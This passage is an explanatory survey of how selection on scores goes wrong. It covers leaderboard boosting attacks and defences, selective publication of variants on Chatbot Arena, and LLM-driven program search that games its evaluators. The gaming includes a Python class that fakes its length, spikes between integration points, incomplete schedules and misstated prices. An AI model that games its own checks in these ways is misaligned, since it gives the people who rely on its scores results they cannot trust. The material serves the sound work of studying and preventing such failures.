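On a test with n = 10,000 items, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or half a percentage point. The best of 1,000 lists scores about 51.6%. The vote does much better because it uses all 1,000 scores.

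A random list's score lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from 50% on average. Inverting the low scorers puts every list on the upper side, so the average list is now right on a share of items equal to

p = 1/2 + √(2/π) × 0.5/√n = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

For 10,000 items, p is 50.4%. On any one item, each list is right with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct votes therefore has a mean of kp and a standard deviation of about √k/2, and the majority is right with probability

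Φ(k(p − 1/2) / (√k/2)) = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 1,000 lists, the square root is 0.252 and Φ(0.252) is 0.60, so the combined list scores about 60% on this test. On new items it scores 50%, because the scores contained no information about them.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring lists instead of inverting them. The majority vote then uses only about half the lists, which gives 57% in this example. They prove that the result exceeds 50% by at least on the order of √(k/n).

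The attack is closely related to evolution strategies. The test score is a linear function of the answers, and its gradient points towards the correct ones. Adding up random answer lists, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on its score, estimates that gradient in the same way as perturbing a policy's weights. Ordinary hill climbing also works, since an attacker who changes one answer at a time learns one correct answer per submission. The table compares the expected scores on 10,000 items.

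| Submissions | Best random list | Changing one answer at a time | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 100% | 78.8% |

Kaggle limited how often entrants could submit and rounded its scores to the nearest 0.00001. The rounding offered no protection, since changing one answer out of 10,000 changes the score by 0.0001, ten times the rounding step. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which ones. As submissions accumulated, the public score became strongly biased, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

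### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's defence, the *Ladder*, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the best reported score is 80%. The Ladder reports 80% for a submission that scores 80.6%, and also for one that scores 50%. It reports 81% for a submission that scores 81.3%, because it also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

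This works because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by a margin η at most about 1/η times, however many submissions the entrant makes. Nearly all the replies are repeats, so there are relatively few possible histories of replies, and each history leads a given entrant to one particular sequence of submissions. Blum and Hardt count every submission that could arise in this way and bound the chance that the test misjudges any of them. With a suitable margin, the error in the reported best score is at most of the order of

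(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions k appears only inside a logarithm in the error bound, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, the explicit form of the bound keeps the error within about 16 percentage points with 95% probability, which is more than the ten points that the vote gains on an unprotected leaderboard. The Ladder's advantage appears with heavier use, since a million submissions loosen the guarantee only to about 19 points, while the vote on an ordinary leaderboard would reach 100%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that an error of 0.01 would require a million test items, and suggests that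 organisers with that much data might do better to give it to the entrants for training. It also points out that an attacker can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission.

In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. The version they used has no preset margin. It requires each improvement to exceed the typical chance difference between the two submissions being compared. Even if any improvement counted, only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists would set a new record, so the attacker gets only a handful of informative scores. A later attack, in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), made better use of those few scores by testing input variables one at a time and noting which one caused the latest jump in the reported score. When the answers had been scrambled, all ten variables that the attack selected matched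 them only by chance, and a model built from them could strongly overfit the public leaderboard.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a *reusable holdout* for analysts who also have training data. The analyst never sees the holdout data directly. For each candidate, a program called Thresholdout compares the average score on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added.

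For example, if a model scores 75% on the training data and 74% on the holdout, the analyst receives only a confirmation. If it scores 90% on the training data and 74% on the holdout, it has overfitted, and the analyst receives a number near 74%. An attacker's random candidates would score about 50% on both sets, so nearly all of them would get the same reply, which would provide no useful information for the vote.

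The noise comes from *differential privacy*, which limits how much a published answer depends on any one person's data. Here it limits how much the replies reveal about any one test item. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of candidates the program can check grows exponentially with the holdout size, n, as long as no more than on the order of n² of them overfit. Beyond that, the guarantee no longer holds and the analyst needs new data.

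### Why ordinary reuse does less harm

These bounds allow for an attacker who designs every submission to extract the answers. Studies published in 2019 found that ordinary researchers and competitors overfit far less than the theory allows. Roelofs and others examined about a hundred Kaggle competitions using fresh test data from the same distribution and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the public scores as "a remarkably good indicator" of the ranking on private data, even when thousands of teams compete.

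Recht, who co-developed augmented random search, also looked for overfitting in image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), he and his coauthors built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, and followed the original procedures closely. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

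Despite these large drops, the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had gained their points by overfitting to the old images, the models with the highest scores should have lost the most. Recht and others concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Picking the luckiest model could not explain the drop on ImageNet either. On 50,000 images, a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about 0.6 points by luck.

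One proposed explanation for the small effect of reuse, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models tend to be right and wrong on the same items. If two models differ on 5% of 10,000 items, the chance variation in the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.22 points. For two models with 75% accuracy and unrelated mistakes, it would be 0.61 points. Choosing the higher-scoring of two similar models therefore benefits less from chance.

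*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting by reusing a test set is harder when there are many classes. The attack can invert low-scoring lists when there are two classes because a wrong guess reveals the right answer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a wrong guess still leaves 999 possibilities.

Blum and Hardt suggest that people may also protect themselves from overfitting by checking only whether a new model scores well above the previous best, which is in effect running the Ladder by hand. When Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it changed only a few places in the top ten. The submissions had little overfitting to correct, since errors were generally slightly higher on the public leaderboard than on the private one.

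Automated tuning can overfit the validation set because it tries many settings and picks the one with the best validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* defines a search as *overtuned* if its final choice performs worse on new data than an earlier choice would have. About 40% of the searches it analysed were overtuned.

### Publishing the best of many private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't extract a fixed answer key. But each score comes from a finite number of votes and so depends partly on chance, and a developer that tests several versions can publish the one that happened to score highest.

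In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few companies were doing this on a large scale. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on a separate vision leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

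Arena scores use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the difference between two scores determines the chance that one model beats the other. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 50-point lead means a 57% chance. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match the later figure.

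They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. It also objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ in quality, which it says Singh and colleagues set arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each add about 11 points, and that this bonus disappears as new votes arrive. It also notes that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. The overlap supports its claim that the voting works as expected,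 but it doesn't answer the objection to selective publication, because a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from chance.

The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, an approximation in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives a bonus of 17.7 points. That approximation is too high for 50 variants, and the exact average is about 14, not far from LMArena's 11. If the variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score averages about 47 points above the mean. About 43 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and about four are luck.

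LMArena is right that large gains come mostly from finding a better model, if "better" means preferred by Arena's users. But testing 50 variants lets a developer choose the one that suits those users best, which gives it an advantage over a developer that submits only one. This matters if Arena users' preferences differ from what the model's other customers need.

Singh and colleagues tested how far a model can be adapted to Arena by training three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge and is not a substitute for human votes on the live site. The experiment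 still shows that gains on one test did not carry over to another.

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish the score of every variant tested and to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, includes neither measure. Developers may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a tested model is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough post-release votes.

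New votes are held-out evaluation, so a score based on them alone would contain no luck from the selection. If the old votes remain in the average, the bonus from that luck shrinks more slowly. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bonus to about seven. Neither score removes the advantage of choosing the variant that Arena's users like best.

### How much luck is in current rankings

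A leaderboard can overstate the winner's score even if every developer submits only one model and nobody tunes on the test, because the top model is probably both good and lucky. This is called the *winner's curse*. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 language model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far each new winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result down, because smaller samples are noisier.

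The paper's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. In its snapshot of 173 models, two tied for first place at 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than the 0.9-point correction. The test could not reliably separate the 13 models in the leading group. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

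To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

These results are consistent with the reassuring ones from 2019. ImageNet's test set has a hundred times as many items as SWE-bench Verified, so its scores are about ten times as precise. Recht and others also compared models over a wide range of accuracy, where small errors rarely change the ranking, while the leading models on SWE-bench Verified have very similar scores.

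*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) extends the problem to variants that developers test privately. Outsiders seldom know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before a published lead stops being convincing. The answer depends on how closely the variants' scores move together. If they always rise and fall together, 27 variants give no more chance of a lucky high score than one. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

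Similar models give less protection than their answers suggest. Yang and Chen compared five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. The correlation between the versions' answers was 0.90 across all the questions, but the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. This is because the overall score weighted the two benchmarks equally, and GSM8K, which has fewer questions, contributed 91% of the chance variation.

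Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by average benchmark score. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance, even assuming its developer had tested only one version. One of the other three leads belonged to the third-place model, and that lead would no longer be convincing if the developer had privately tried as few as three versions.

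## Program search in which a language model proposes the changes

The searches in the previous section could influence their scores only through the answers or models they submitted. In program search, each candidate is code that the evaluator runs, so it has many more ways to interfere with its own scoring. The best-known program search system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

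### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot change. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Choose some of the better-scoring programs from a store of earlier ones.
2. Show them to a language model, along with the description and any advice from the user, and ask for a changed version.
3. Run the new program for a limited time and compute its score.
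4. Add it to the store, where a higher score gives it a better chance of becoming a parent.

Karpathy's autoresearch works in much the same way, except that it builds only on the best script so far instead of a whole population.

Georgiev and colleagues use a graph problem to explain why it helps to search among programs. The task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. Ordinary hill climbing would add or remove one of the 1,225 possible lines at a time and could get stuck at any of a huge number of irregular local optima. The best graph is very regular, so a short program can generate it. Most of the irregular local optima probably have no short program, so a search among programs may avoid them.

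However, a language model takes far longer to write a program than a computer takes to add a line to a graph, so in most of these experiments the evolving programs were themselves search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and was scored on the best construction it reached. A single call to the language model could then lead to millions of quick trials.

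### Exploits written in code

A search over a robot's weights can exploit only what the robot's movements can reach. A program can also change what the evaluator's own commands mean. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. A program can do this in three lines of Python:

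```
class Answer(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

If the evaluator counts the points in an answer by checking its reported length, it counts 1,000 for every answer of this type, even an empty one. The evaluation function stays as the user wrote it. The mathematician's remark doesn't include a score or a fix. One possible fix is to make the program write its answer to a file as plain numbers and have the evaluator read and count them.

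Other exploits take advantage of numerical errors, as Sims's twitching swimmers did. The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

(smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411, and they knew of functions that reach about 0.37. When AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting how the evaluator estimated the integrals.

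Suppose, for example, that an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A function with a spike 100 high and a millionth wide at each of those points has a true area of 0.01. The evaluator measures only the tops of the spikes and reports an area of 100.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant over intervals of a fixed width. That would leave no room for spikes between sampling points, and the evaluator could compute the integrals as finite sums. They used this restriction on several related problems and improved the previous bounds.

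The evaluator can also count a failure as a success. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that generates jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a language model's safeguards. In early runs, the search sometimes made the jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successful attacks. Counting them as failures reduced the problem.

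Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a similar fault in a system for speeding up GPU code. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, and claimed that some of the system's programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. After an outside user tested the code, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a small share of cases, the exploit let a program avoid the correctness check. The company said it had since made its evaluation more robust.

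Some surprising scores are legitimate. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues believed was the complete answer. When they examined the polynomials it had used, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to sum to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

### A probe that improved less than its search score

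Noise can mislead a program search even when the evaluator has no loophole. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes were meant to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a standard design, tried about 2,500 designs, and scored each by a weighted error rate on validation prompts.

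On the test prompts, the weighted error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the evolved one, close to the 2.50% of the best hand-designed probe trained on the same short prompts. The gain was smaller than the researchers expected from the validation scores. Kramár and colleagues blame noise, because the search keeps some probes that score well thanks to a lucky random start. They reduced the noise by training each design from several random starts. The test prompts also deliberately differed from the validation prompts, so luck may not explain the whole gap.

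The search objective left out known jailbreaks, and the evolved probe missed 11.3% of them, compared with 2.4% for the starting design. It improved most on attacks hidden in very long prompts, where the miss rate fell from 88% to 5%.

### How one exploit spreads

Once an exploit has the highest score, the search starts to build on it. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, came across a clear case while comparing three methods of program search. One task was to order database transactions so that they finish quickly. Each program had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions, and its score was

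1,000,000 / (1 + total running time)

The evaluator checked that the schedule put its transactions in a valid order, but not that it included all of them. The best complete schedule took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. Another program scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297, which took 46 units and scored 21,277. A less conspicuous program left out about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 4,973.

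Once the search has found the exploit, real improvements count for very little. A complete schedule that raised the score from 4,386 to 4,500 would still rank below every copy of the exploit.

How quickly the exploit takes over depends on how the system chooses parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) used the standard settings of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. These settings divide the store into five populations, called islands, with at most five programs each. About 70% of parents come from the top fifth of the scores, which on an island of five is a single program. An exploit that reaches first place therefore becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs, and its descendants can soon fill the other four places. After every 50 new programs, the system copies the best programs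 to neighbouring islands.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports such a takeover in the logs of the transaction task. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. For all five tasks, the team then checked the best program from each run.

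| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data broadcasts (Cloudcast) | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data broadcasts (Cloudcast) | A plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
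| Circle packing | No invalid answers | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No invalid answers | 0 of 120 |

The false prices were the hardest to catch because the Cloudcast simulator calculated the cost of a plan from network prices that the program supplied, so running the program again gave the same false cost. The team found the fault only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks check the answer itself, and no exploit won on either task.

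### Exact checks, critics and a second agent

Stricter arithmetic closes some gaps. Several of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied depend on where a function last changes sign, which rounding errors can obscure. They tried a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers, which they describe as leaky, and a slower one that used exact fractions. For the touching spheres, they could accept tiny overlaps, because known mathematical results turn a close enough approximation into an exact solution. But exact arithmetic doesn't help when the evaluator is missing a condition. An evaluator that computed running times perfectly would still have accepted the schedule with three transactions.

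A language model can check the user's setup for missing conditions before the search begins. The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes one that looks for patterns known to lead to exploits. They describe it as effective at catching common ones, but exploits still often appeared during the search. One mathematician said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Participants usually ran a short experiment first, watched what it did, corrected the setup and started again.

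Ishibashi and colleagues tested a safeguard that works during the search. In their system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each program and a second agent inspects the code. If the second agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator, the system keeps that program out of the pool of parents. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens. In half of the conditions, the agents could also look up the history of earlier trials.

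| Model writing the programs | Trial history | Second agent | Programs per run | Rejected as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
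| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

The best scores reported by Ishibashi and colleagues don't support their claim that the second agent improved the stronger model's results. Without the trial history, the scores were the same whether or not the second agent was used, and with the history, runs that used the second agent did worse. The second agent also used tokens, which left fewer for writing programs. It didn't help the weaker model, which had no exploits to remove.

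Without the second agent, the stronger model's highest scores exceeded ten billion. The sum of the radii in a valid packing cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, because the areas of the circles add up to at most 1, and for a given total area the sum is largest when all the circles are equal. The researchers discarded every score above 3 after the search and still found valid packings as good as those from the protected runs. Checking scores against such a limit takes little computation, but it catches only absurd scores, so a packing whose circles overlap slightly would pass.

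The paper also concludes that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The evidence comes from two models on one task, and the weaker model also judged whether a program was an exploit. Still, the unprotected runs support this conclusion, since only the stronger model produced impossible scores.

### Does evolution earn its cost?

The simplest alternative to evolution is to give the language model the same task description repeatedly and keep the best program it writes. This is the random search described in the first section, with the language model as the sampling distribution. To justify its added complexity, an evolutionary method should find better programs with the same compute.

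*Evolution or Illusion?* mainly compares evolutionary methods with one another. It tests OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve with GPT-5-mini on the five tasks in the audit above, giving each method 40 independent runs of 200 iterations per task. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs, but the ranking of the methods changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX had the worst average score for a single run but the best score when only the best of 40 runs counted.

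The best way to divide a fixed budget between runs and iterations also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve needed only 40 iterations per run to reach its highest score, and Oved and colleagues count any further iterations as waste. But that score belongs to the program that left out 297 transactions, so 40 iterations is how long the search took to find the fault.

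The exploit also distorts AdaEvolve's average score per run, which was the highest of the three methods at 4,766. Two of its 40 runs contained the exploit. If both scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is lower than either competing method's average.

The token comparison tests the same three methods against plain sampling, which draws 8,000 independent programs per task. An evolutionary proposal took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and a fresh sample took 4,000 to 6,000, because the proposal's prompt includes earlier programs, which grow longer as the search proceeds. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times the compute. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's, as a range over the three methods, after the team removed the exploits.

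| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that on this problem, editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time.

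They conclude that the advantage of evolution is often an accounting artefact, but their results suggest that the exploits mattered more. Counting tokens instead of programs lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 of the 15 leads were already 5% or less with equal numbers of programs. Removing the exploits cut AdaEvolve's lead on transaction scheduling from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. The extra samples made little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. On four of the five tasks, the last doubling of samples raised the best score by less than 1.4%. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might have widened its lead.

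The results also depend on the language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution led by an average of 30% at equal token counts, and by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast.

A lead of a few per cent can also be large for a particular task. In circle packing, AlphaEvolve improved on the best human result by 0.07%, from 2.6340 to 2.6358. Evolution's lead over sampling is up to 4%, more than 50 times as large. With a 4% gap, sampling would stop at roughly 2.53, far short of a record.

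Ishibashi and colleagues found that how a system spends its tokens on each program also matters. With 40 million tokens and GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenEvolve wrote 1,510 programs, each in a single call, and reached 2.541. Vesper, whose agents could run and debug their code before submitting it, wrote 452 programs and reached 2.636 with its trial history and second agent removed. But OpenEvolve may have been a weak baseline in these runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, it averaged 2.547 per run with the smaller GPT-5-mini and about a ninth as many tokens.

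## Why picking the highest score favours exploits

The best-scoring program in the transaction-scheduling task left out 297 of its 300 transactions, although nothing in the search was designed to look for gaps in the evaluator. Keeping the highest scores was enough. To see why, write each candidate's score as

score = intended value + error

A candidate's intended value is how well it serves the designers' goal. Its error is everything else that raises or lowers its score, such as measurement noise, a bug in the simulator or a missing condition in the objective. Even if the errors of all candidates average zero, the highest-scoring candidate's error is above zero on average, as with the winner's curse on leaderboards.

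### How much of the winning score is error

Suppose that n candidates are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The winner then leads only through its error, which for large n averages roughly

σ√(2 ln n)

The chance that a normal error exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). It falls to 1 in n when x is about √(2 ln n), so the largest of n errors is typically about that many standard deviations. This estimate is somewhat too high for searches of ordinary size. For 1,000 candidates it gives 3.7σ, while the exact average of the largest error is 3.2σ. With a million candidates, the exact average is only 4.9σ.

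Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people choose between options by their estimated value. In their simplest example, three options have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than the paper originally reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 instead of 0.22 for options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time.

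Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected before measuring. If values and errors are independent and normal with mean zero, and their variances are s² and σ², the correction is

expected value = score × s² / (s² + σ²)

With both variances equal to 1, half of any high score is error, on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is true value. Picking by true value would give 3.2. Noise of this kind wastes some of the search and makes the winner look better than it is, but more candidates still produce better winners.

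### Rare errors that beat everything else

Exploits are a different kind of error because most candidates never trigger the fault, while the few that do can score much higher as a result. Suppose that ordinary candidates' scores follow a standard normal distribution and equal their intended values. Suppose also that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 6 but has an intended value of 0, the same as an average candidate. The chance of finding at least one exploit in n random draws is then 1 − 0.999^n.

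| Draws | Chance of meeting an exploit | Best ordinary score, on average | Intended value of the winner, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 3.7 | 0.02 |

If the search draws an exploit, that exploit almost always has the highest score, because an ordinary candidate scores above 6 only about once in a billion draws. The winner's average value peaks at around 150 draws and then falls almost to zero, while its average score keeps rising.

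Making the exploit ten times rarer only delays its discovery, since a search of 10,000 draws would again have a 63% chance of finding it. Lowering its score gives better protection. If the exploit scored 3 instead of 6, an ordinary candidate would usually beat it, and it would win only about a quarter of the 1,000-draw searches in which it appeared.

Scoring the winner a second time exposes a score that was high by luck, but an exploit that works every time will score 6 again. A held-out test can catch the exploit only if the test doesn't contain the same fault.

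### What hill climbing changes

Random search finds exploits as often as its distribution produces them, but hill climbing finds one only if a path of rising scores leads there. Hill climbing can therefore miss an exploit that 5,000 random draws would almost certainly find. To reach HalfCheetah's cartwheel, for example, a policy first had to go through a phase of falling over. Hill climbing can also quickly reach an exploit that random draws would almost never find, if every small step towards it raises the score.

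Hill climbing also refines an exploit once it has found one. Suppose that one random draw in 1,000 contains a crude version of an exploit, and that perfecting it takes five more numbers, each in the right tenth of its range. Random search gets everything right about once in 100 million draws. A hill climber that already has the crude version can redraw one number at a time. If each correct number raises the score, it needs about ten tries per number, or 50 in all. Hill climbing improves legitimate solutions efficiently for the same reason.

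Populations and random restarts add to the risk because they give the search more starting points, and only one of those points has to lead uphill to a fault.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The earlier sections include examples of all four, although the boundaries between the mechanisms are not sharp.

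| Kind | Why the score and the goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score includes noise, and selection favours lucky noise | A training script that wins through a favourable random seed |
| Extremal | The score follows the goal for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones | Sims's swimmers, whose rapid twitching turned small calculation errors into large ones |
| Causal | The score and the goal usually go together, but raising the score doesn't bring about the goal | The evolved radio, which had an oscillating output but no oscillator |
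| Adversarial | Someone who wants a high score manipulates the measure | The boosting attack on a leaderboard |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to handle, because a Bayesian correction like the one above can remove it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between score and goal can change sharply once the search leaves the familiar range. The exploit in the worked example is extremal, since the score predicts value perfectly for 999 candidates in 1,000.

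*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that, even without a sharp change, a score is a poorer guide to value among the highest-scoring candidates. If value and error are normally distributed with equal variances, the correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all candidates but 0.30 among the top 1% of scores.

### Light and heavy tails

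Whether a high score still indicates high value depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors follow a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows. If the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, that chance shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/x².

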